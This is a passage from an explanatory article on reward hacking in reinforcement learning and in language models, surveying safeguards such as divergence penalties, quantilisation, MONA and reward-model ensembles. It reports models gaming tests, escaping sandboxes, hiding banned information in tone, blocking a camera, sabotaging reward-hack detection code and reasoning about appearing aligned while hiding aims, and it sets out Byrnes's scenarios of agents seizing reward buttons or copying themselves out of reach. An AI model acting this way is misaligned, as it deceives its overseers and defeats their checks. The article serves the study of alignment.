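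Greater ability could be part of the answer. Suppose a loophole always earns a reward of 1. A model that solves a problem honestly 20% of the time gains 0.8 on average by using the loophole, while a model that solves it 90% of the time gains only 0.1. So training pushes the more capable model towards the loophole much less strongly. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that larger models have smaller gaps.

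But it can't explain Anthropic's results. Most of the sandbox tasks had no honest solution, so a more able model had just as much to gain by escaping. Mythos 5.2 must have been more willing to leave a task unfinished, or better at recognising a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% may therefore overstate the difference in how the models act when they don't suspect a test.

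Another plausible cause is that developers closed loopholes in the training environments. Gray Swan points out that models often pick up the habit during training, when they earn reward for getting past a check whether or not they did the work, so with a better check the habit no longer earns reward. Google's use of its monitors shows that at least one developer is working on this, although its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate in the table. If better checks are the cause, the improvement came from reward specification, and the learning algorithm could have stayed the same.

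The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) warns that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from those of the algorithm, the data and the method of sampling a model's responses. To separate them here, a developer would have to train an older and a newer model in the same environments, with the same loopholes, and compare how often each learned to use them. The closest evidence comes from the experiments with open models, where a range of models hacked consistently across training settings when the environments allowed it.

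## Changes to the algorithm that limit the damage of a flawed reward

A developer who finds a loophole can close it by changing the reward. To guard against loopholes nobody has found, the developer can change the learning algorithm so that a flawed reward does less harm. Some methods limit how strongly the algorithm optimises the reward, some correct for a known pattern of errors, and others treat the reward as evidence about the goal. All of them require the designer to know something besides the reward.

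### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

The usual safeguard for language models is a penalty on drifting from a reference copy of the model. The algorithm then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model learns from responses much like those the starting model writes, so its scores should be most reliable there. The penalty therefore assumes that the serious errors lie far from the starting policy.

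When each prompt gets a single response, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes a certain nonsense response once in a million times, and a faulty reward model scores it 10 and every other response 0. With β = 1, the trained model writes the nonsense about 2% of the time. If the score is 20, it writes the nonsense 99.8% of the time. The penalty restrains a rare exploit only if the reward for it isn't too large compared with β.

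A larger β protects more against a flawed reward, but it also limits real improvement. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected the true score in much the same way as stopping training earlier.

A penalty on changed actions can also be too small when a few different actions take the agent to very different states. The boat in CoastRunners could reach the lagoon by changing only a few turns, so the penalty might barely increase. *Correlated Proxies* proposes penalising changes in the states an agent visits instead.

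### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for people's wealth but not their height. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while their divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

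A policy could copy the starting model except that, with probability 10/t, it gives a response whose reward exceeds t because of an error. This would add at least about 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. The penalty depends on how rarely the starting model gives such responses. In the table, the starting model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

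| Size of the error, t | How often the policy exploits it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the reward errors have a heavy tail, the policy can keep its extra reward with almost no penalty by exploiting larger errors less often. In the last row, it behaves like the starting model 99.999% of the time, so users get almost no benefit from the training.

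The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still improve the true reward. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the divergence at a target.

They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and they acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice.

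They examined two reward models to see which case applies. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail, although one model's scores for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for text with extreme scores. The highest score they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the chat model was so unlikely to write that text that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward.

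A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, and a developer can rule them out for a reward model by capping its scores. But a limit on scores doesn't make the reward safe, since the verifier that accepted every response containing "python" never gave more than 1.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

If the true reward rises and then falls during training, a developer could stop at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule for deciding when to stop without measuring the true reward. The rule needs only an upper limit on how wrong the proxy is.

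A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the corresponding reward, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The angle between two reward functions' directions measures how much they disagree. The two functions rank all policies identically at 0° and in opposite orders at 180°.

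Training first moves in the direction of the proxy. It eventually reaches a boundary, because an agent can't spend more than 100% of its time in one place. Training then has to follow the boundary in a direction that matches the proxy less closely, and moving that way may lower the true reward.

Suppose the designer believes that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward could be as far as φ + θ from the direction of travel. It is certain to rise only while φ + θ is below 90°. In terms of the proxy, training should stop when

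proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the largest possible gain

Training can continue until the gain has dropped to 17% of its maximum for θ = 10°, 50% for θ = 30°, and 87% for θ = 60°. A designer with little confidence in the proxy therefore has to stop almost at once.

Karwowski's team tested the rule in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 tests without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because the rule protects against every reward function within the angle θ, and the true reward would usually have kept rising.

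If the true angle is larger than θ, the true reward can fall as far as it would with no rule. A designer could estimate the angle by paying experts to judge some behaviour. The method also requires the frequency of every action in every state, which is hard to estimate in a large environment, so its perfect record in small environments is weak evidence about how it would perform on language models.

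### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as an alternative to maximisation. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, a way of choosing options that the designer considers reasonably safe. It ranks the options by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The house with ten rooms, whose observed rewards run from 0.1 to 1, shows the benefit and drawback of this approach. In the bad case, the true rewards of the rooms with the highest and lowest observed rewards are swapped. With f = 0.5 and all rooms equally likely, a quantiliser picks one of the five rooms with the highest observed rewards and stays there.

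| Behaviour | Average true reward, readings right | Average true reward, two rooms swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the best-looking room | 1 | 0.1 |
| Picks one of the top five | 0.8 | 0.62 |

The quantiliser gives up 0.2 per step when the readings are right. In the bad case its regret is 0.38 instead of 0.9.

A quantiliser makes no option more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the base distribution produces an exploit once in 10,000 attempts and f is 1%, the quantiliser uses that exploit at most 1% of the time, however large the false reward. The divergence penalty limits only an average, so a very rare response can still become vastly more common.

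The designer still has to choose f. Best-of-n sampling is close to a quantiliser with f = 1/n, and Gao and colleagues found that its true score eventually fell as n grew. Kwa and colleagues analysed picking at random among options whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the reward are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true quality to its level without selection, because nearly all the options above the threshold are there because of errors.

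Quantilisation also fails if exploits are common in the base distribution. Suppose a house has a kitchen and a short-circuiting shower that both appear to give high reward, and 99 of its 100 doors lead to the shower. A robot that picks a door at random ends up there 99% of the time, while one that picks a room at random does so half the time. The designer therefore has to know which set of options the robot should sample from to make exploits rare. When an agent must keep moving between states, the general version with a proven guarantee evaluates every possible policy, which is impractical.

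### Correcting the update for known error rates

A designer who knows how often a verifier makes mistakes can try to undo them. Cai and colleagues developed two ways to do this, both assuming that errors depend only on whether a response is right. Their backward correction replaces the reward r with

(r − f₊) / (1 − f₊ − f₋)

where f₊ and f₋ are the false positive and false negative rates. With rates of 10% and 20%, an accepted response gets 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A right response then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as with a perfect verifier. The denominator is Youden's J, so the correction becomes noisy for a poor verifier. With rates of 40% and 50%, the two values would be 6 and −4.

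The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, f₋. It multiplies the direction that makes a response more likely by f₋ if the verifier accepts the response, and by f₋ − 1 if the verifier rejects it. In the example, f₋ is 0.2, so the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. Training therefore pushes the model away from wrong responses, which makes right ones more likely.

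Both corrections must be applied after GRPO compares the responses in a group. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the reward, and GRPO's advantage formula cancels both changes. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai's correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. That description makes sense for random errors, which only shrink the average update.

Cai's team estimated f₋ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that serves as a second checker. Suppose the main verifier accepts 80 answers and rejects 120, and TinyV finds 2 right answers in a sample of 12 rejected ones. That implies about 20 of the 120 rejected answers are right, so the main verifier wrongly rejects about 20 of 100 right answers, or 20%.

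These are average scores on six mathematics tests, with an ordinary rule-based verifier as the main source of reward:

| Model | Rule-based reward | Overturning rejections only | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

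The gains over the rule-based reward are consistent but small, between 1.4 and 2.4 points. Simply overturning rejections when TinyV marked the answer correct helped only one of the four models. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the same kind of second check added 2.6 to 2.8 points. TinyV's own false positives might explain the difference, but that study doesn't give their rate.

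Cai's group also tested errors that violated their assumption. The verifier rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong ones. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. However, the false positives depended on a hash of each response, so the model had no practical way to learn to trigger them.

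The correction fails when the wrong labels follow the model's own mistakes. The forward method was one of the five algorithms that failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments, even though they gave it the true noise rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. It didn't reliably help with the human errors in the BIRD database questions either. Models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected questions, and one scored significantly lower than it did with plain GRPO.

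The mistaken answer key for 17 × 24 shows why. If half of all keys are wrong, the average false negative rate is about 50%, and the forward weights are +0.5 and −0.5. These weights still push the model towards 398, the wrong answer in that key, and the average error rate can't be used to identify which problems need the opposite correction.

### Using a trusted checker on some steps

A trusted verifier may be too expensive to use on every response. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use was enough by alternating between a perfect verifier and one with a systematic error. When the faulty verifier alone would have made learning plateau, using the perfect one on every tenth step meant that learning was only delayed. When the faulty verifier alone would have caused a collapse, using the perfect one on every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the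 perfect one on every second step.

In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, after which the faulty verifier accepted everything. Every advantage on the steps with the faulty verifier was then zero, so the model learned only from the trusted steps. This explains why a plateau became a delay. In a collapse, the faulty steps reinforce bad behaviour before their advantages reach zero, and one trusted step in ten isn't enough to counteract the other nine.

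Like decoupled feedback, the method works because the trigger can't affect the trusted verdict. But it assumes a trusted checker, which exists for arithmetic but not for many of the tasks where developers use imperfect verifiers.

A different approach is to detect shortcut-taking from the model's internal activity. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction in this activity that tracked shortcut-taking, then reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on it. They tested this on Phi-4-mini, a small model that could overwrite the program evaluating its code. Cheating fell from 99.9% of cases to 24.9%, and the success rate on the programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The test covered only one kind of exploit. A model might also learn to take shortcuts that this measure misses, much as the model in Google's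 accidental experiment took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

### Reading the reward as evidence about the goal

The methods so far still maximise the supplied reward or a corrected version of it. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent asks what the designer must have wanted in order to write this reward. It assumes that the designer chose a proxy that worked well in the environment where they developed it. By Bayes' rule,

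P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is large when the proxy leads to behaviour with a high true return in the development environment.

Suppose a designer develops a robot's reward in a yard with a dirt path and some grass. The designer can choose between two proxy rewards, one that keeps the robot on the path and one that sends it across the grass. Taking the path is worth 5 to the designer. Crossing the grass is worth 3 if the designer wants to protect it and 7 if not. If the chance of choosing a proxy is proportional to e raised to the true value of the behavior it produces, a designer who wants to protect the grass picks the path proxy 88% of the time, and one who doesn't picks it 12% of the time. A robot that started with equal probabilities for the two kinds of designer and received the path proxy would then assign an 88% probability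 to the designer wanting the grass protected.

The yard contained no lava, so the proxy provides no evidence about lava. A designer who had never thought about it might have left its reward at 0, and an ordinary agent would treat that 0 as an instruction. Under inverse reward design, the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was before. If it later has to cross a field with lava in the middle, it might face these returns:

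| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava destroys the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 8 | −42 |
| Around the lava | 5 | 5 |

If the robot thinks lava has only a 2% chance of being destructive, going straight across is worth 7 on average and still looks better than going around. Hadfield-Menell's team therefore had the robot sample plausible true rewards and choose the plan with the highest worst-case value across them. In their simulated grids, robots that planned this way entered lava far less often than robots that treated the proxy reward as the true one.

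The same caution makes a robot avoid harmless things it hasn't seen before. The method also needs a model of the development environment and a list of features that might matter. Comparing the proxy reward with all the others the designer could have written takes a lot of computation.

This method would not have helped with the CoastRunners boat. The score failed as a proxy in the same game it was chosen for, because the researchers hadn't foreseen the behavior it would lead to. An agent that assumed they had chosen the score well for that game would have concluded that they probably wanted the boat to circle in the lagoon.

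### Reward models that disagree

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. The models are usually trained on the same comparisons but from different random starting points. The developer then gives each response the lowest of the models' scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This resembles the pessimism of offline algorithms.

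| Response | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Exploit | 6.0, 5.0, 0.5, 4.0, 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

A policy trained on the average would prefer the exploit, and one trained on the lowest score would prefer the sound answer.

In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in a set-up modelled on Gao and colleagues' experiments. Using the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. It also reduced overoptimisation in PPO, and adding a small divergence penalty prevented it. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because models trained on the same data sometimes made the same mistake and all gave the exploit a high score. Ensembles did better when their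 members had also been pretrained separately than when the members differed only in their final training.

Using different commercial models doesn't guarantee independence either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining such votes closed at most 11% of the gap to fully independent judges. Another study had more success, neutralising two phrases that fool judges, but neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

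### Rewarding each step on its own

Some exploits take several steps, with an early action that makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for these by changing how far ahead the algorithm optimises. Instead of maximising the return, an agent trained with MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, chooses the action with the highest

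immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. TAMER also ignored future rewards.

In the first test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, the later reward for passing the tests did not affect how the model learned to write them. The model trained with MONA earned less of the supplied reward but did better on separate, thorough tests, although both versions received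 the same feedback.

In the second test, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance but didn't affect the MONA model's, which stayed at about the best level possible without using nationality.

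The third test of MONA used a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, whereas with MONA it learned to push in one. Lengthening the optimisation horizon brought the exploit back. In Karwowski's experiments, short-sighted agents also suffered smaller drops in true reward.

MONA doesn't prevent an exploit that takes only one step. In the programming test, a model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It could also learn to write persuasive nonsense if that earned approval. An overseer also won't approve a brilliant move if they can't see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. Because of this drawback,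 they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they consider monitoring for exploits a better first step.

The approval also must not depend on what actually happens. In one version of the loan test, the overseer let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based its approval on the result. The model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, so the exploit returned.

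*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the grid's perfect approval with approval from trained classifiers. The classifiers estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour and the probability that it was part of an exploit, and the agent received the difference as approval.

| Training | Exploits the camera | Does what was intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
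| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows show results after about a million training steps, from data that the original team released. The last row comes from a run of only 1,536 steps, so its agent may have had too little training. The lack of exploits in that run is also weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails at the task may not yet be able to carry out the exploit either.

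### The outside information each method needs

Gupta and Joshi's review found no method shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors at once. Only seven of the studies it covered tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Designers therefore have to choose a method based on what they know about the task and the likely errors in its reward.

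| Method | Outside information it needs | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence penalty | A starting policy that already behaves acceptably | Heavy-tailed errors, or large rewards for rare exploits |
| Early stopping | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | The true angle exceeds the limit |
| Quantilisation | A base distribution in which exploits are rare | Many options lead to the same exploit |
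| Corrected updates | The verifier's error rates | Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes |
| Trusted-checker mixing | Correct verdicts on 10% to 50% of steps | Too few trusted steps to prevent a collapse |
| Penalty on internal signs of shortcuts | Examples of shortcuts and access to the model's activity | Shortcuts that leave different signs |
| Inverse reward design | The development environment and the features that might matter | A proxy that already failed in that environment |
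| Reward model ensemble | Reward models that make different mistakes | Mistakes that all of them share |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge a step before seeing its outcome | Single-step exploits, or approval based on outcomes |

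## Whether a correct reward would be enough

The safeguards above are all meant for a reward that may be wrong. Researchers disagree about how hard it is to find a correct reward, and experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even from one.

### A reward for collecting pebbles

Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals about where they are.

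"Reward is Enough" suggests that the choice of reward may hardly matter to whether an agent becomes intelligent. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent machinery and build a company. An agent with some other simple reward would need many of the same skills.

Silver and colleagues' claim is about the abilities an agent can learn from a reward. They distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal. Their claim doesn't help a designer who chooses the wrong reward, since an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would use all its skills to collect them, even if the designer wanted something else. They also don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, endgames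 and much else about chess and Go from wins and losses alone. Those games have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so they avoid most of the difficulty of choosing a reward.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single number can't account for all of intelligence. They prefer agents with several separate rewards, partly because they consider a single reward too risky for an AI that has to respect human values. The delivery robot's goal, which includes a limit on average energy use, is a simple example of one that a single number can't express.

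### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, discuss how users could direct such an agent, a question the pebble example leaves open. They criticise rewards based on "human prejudgement", where a person rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. Someone who rates cake recipes by reading them can reward only the recipes that look good to them. A grounded reward would come from the people who ate the cake. Other grounded signals include exam results, resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a new material.

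In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a neural network turns such signals into a reward that suits the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The combination then changes over time in response to the user's satisfaction. If an agent were told to make paperclips, its reward would change as people became concerned, before it had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people revise the goals they set each other, and they accept that their method can't guarantee perfect alignment.

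The scheme resembles the search for the best reward in Hungry-Thirsty, where a program could calculate the designer's measure exactly. The scheme instead relies on users' satisfaction, which is only a proxy for what is good for them. Users may also reward a method because they believe it works, which treats a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a simple example in which even slightly confusing the two leads to very bad behaviour. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) adds that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict.

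Silver now runs a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. Its investor Sequoia Capital says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains agents by reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data.

### A choice among bad rewards

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like reinforcement learning agents, agrees in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that agents of this kind could become extremely capable. But he thinks the proposal doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reward. An agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years' time could accumulate money and bribe the examiner. If the reward included the user's feedback, the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback.

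Changing how the signals are combined doesn't help if every available combination rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a fitness agent's daily reward is the user's hours of sleep plus w times their steps in thousands, and user feedback can change only w.

| What the agent does | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep | Reward, w = 1 | Reward, w = 0 | Reward, w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades the user to take a walk | 9,000 | 7 | 16 | 7 | −2 |
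| Shakes the tracker | 60,000 | 7 | 67 | 7 | −53 |
| Does nothing | 3,000 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Shaking the tracker is best when w is positive, doing nothing is best when w is negative, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of the three options when w is zero. The designer could add heart rate to the reward, since a paint shaker doesn't raise it, but the agent might then find that frightening the user raises it more than a walk does.

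Byrnes calls a reward function with 100 adjustable weights a "100-dimensional snake pit" and claims that every setting of those weights is dangerous. He supports this with examples rather than a proof, and invites anyone who disagrees to write down a reward function for him to attack.

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works for now. Developers train an agent, see what it does, change the reward and train it again, as the Gran Turismo engineers did. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. Such an agent could hide its aims, or copy itself somewhere its developers can't reach. Tests on weaker agents can't show whether he is right.

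### Objections to Byrnes

One commenter argued that companies would have to solve reward hacking before they could build very capable agents. An agent that earns reward by writing convincing but worthless research papers will not become good at research, so progress would stall until someone found a better reward.

Byrnes replied that a simple reward button would be good enough for business. The owner could promise to press it once the agent had earned a billion dollars, after a waiting period to check how it got the money. The owner wouldn't have to understand the work, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This would work until the agent could seize the button. He thought the button wouldn't work for AI safety research, because people have often accepted wrong arguments in that field, and the agent would learn to produce whatever convinced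 them. The commenter thought checking research is much easier than doing it, and called this their biggest disagreement.

Another commenter doubted the examples of coercion, arguing that an agent is too weak to force anyone to do anything while it is still forming its values, so it should learn from honest feedback. Byrnes compared this to expecting a chess program to learn early on that losing its queen is bad, and therefore never to discover a queen sacrifice. An agent that can run a company and never stops learning would have to be good at finding strategies that seemed bad in its early experience.

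A third suggested that Silver might reasonably expect developers to have time to fix the problem before agents become dangerous. Byrnes answered that nobody will know whether a solution exists until someone finds it. That uncertainty is a reason to start early, but it doesn't show how much time developers have.

### What human instincts suggest about rewards

Byrnes does think a solution probably exists, based on the example of humans. He regards the brain as a reinforcement learning system with an innate reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. In most people, something in this function also makes them care about other people's welfare for its own sake, though nobody knows how that part works. So at least one reward function can produce agents that are both capable and kind, given a human upbringing.

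Byrnes suspects that the human brain's reward function responds to thoughts as well as behaviour, since a person can feel bad just from learning that a distant friend is suffering. Nearly all rewards in AI depend only on what an agent visibly does. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares a negative reward for lying with one for getting caught lying. The first sounds much better, but the two are the same in practice, because the program that assigns the reward can only penalise the lies it detects.

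Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, and calls for a field that would study human drives and invent new kinds of reward.

A reward that depends on a model's thoughts would require a way to read them that still works after training. Reading the model's written reasoning can fail this test. When Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, the model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

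Commenters also criticised Byrnes's comparison between people, who learn to drive in about 30 hours, and self-driving cars, which took 15 years and billions of dollars. People start with years of experience of the world, and engineers have spent a century adapting roads to them, so the brain's reward function probably explains little of the gap. This objection weakens his case that brain-like agents will overtake language models more than his case for studying rewards. Byrnes mostly exempts today's language models from his warnings because they get much of their behaviour from imitating people's writing. That exemption applies less as more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

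### Whether an agent wants its reward

*Reward is enough* assumes that the agent maximises its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that training doesn't usually produce an agent that aims to do this. A policy gradient update strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded actions, which need not include any representation of reward.

Suppose someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press the button. It might even avoid doing so, since that would train it to care about the button and to leave rubbish on the floor. Turner compares this with people who avoid a drug because they know it would be intensely rewarding.

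The convergence proof for Q-learning holds only for an agent that keeps trying everything, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though the optimal values would include the value of pressing the button. Turner concludes that such theorems don't apply to a real-world robot, because it would soon destroy itself if it tried everything even once.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, searches through possible future moves. If it has learned to favor capturing pieces, enough search will reveal when a capture loses the game, and it will then pass up the capture. Turner replied that AlphaZero's search relies on learned estimates of each position, not directly on the reward, and he has limited the essay's main claim to policy gradient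 methods that don't plan. This limit matters because Silver and Sutton want their agents to plan with a learned model of the world.

Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. In a December 2025 follow-up, Turner accepted this and considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still didn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

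The follow-up also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that writes the expected test results into its program has found an unintended way to pass, but this doesn't show that it cares about the number it receives as reward. That would require evidence that it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Its written reasoning isn't enough to tell, since "to get a higher reward" may just be another way of saying "to do well".

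Byrnes agrees that agents tend to want the things that come just before the reward, rather than the reward signal itself. This doesn't reassure him much, because an agent that wants someone to press the reward button may still take control of the button.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

In an early experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with a coin in every level. The agent earned reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it was using those skills to pursue the wrong goal.

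The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level. The cleaning robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its owner trains it with the dock in the top-right cell and then moves the dock to the top-left, the robot will still go right, right and up. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, although the reward function stayed the same.

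An agent that keeps learning can correct such a mistake, since it earns no reward when it misses the coin. Byrnes points out two exceptions: actions that can't be undone, such as the agent altering its own reward function, and situations the agent deliberately avoids and so never learns about.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes a related effect in a language model. The researchers prompted the model to cheat on programming tests, threw out every response that cheated, and trained the model on the honest solutions without the prompt. The model then cheated more often than it had before training. Many of the honest solutions included reasoning about the tests and how to pass them, and training had strengthened that reasoning along with the code. The experiment used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, but the same examples would have earned a high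 reward if only the final program were checked.

### Cheating that spread, and an instruction that contained it

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed these tricks.

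The model learned to cheat because cheating earned reward. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that had never earned reward. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time.

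After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. The researchers got better results with a much simpler change, adding a line to the training instructions that said reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that once it had permission, it no longer treated cheating as a guide to how it should behave elsewhere.

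The researchers chose environments with known loopholes and taught the model about the tricks in advance, so these figures don't show how often this happens in normal training. The comparison between instructions is stronger evidence, because the same cheating earned the same reward under both.

The same reward can have different effects because the instructions are part of the state in the policy gradient update. A response that cheats can get the same reward and advantage in two training runs, but one update makes cheating more likely after an instruction that allows it, and the other after an instruction that doesn't. How each update changes the model's other behavior depends on what the network has already learned.

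### What the division leaves out

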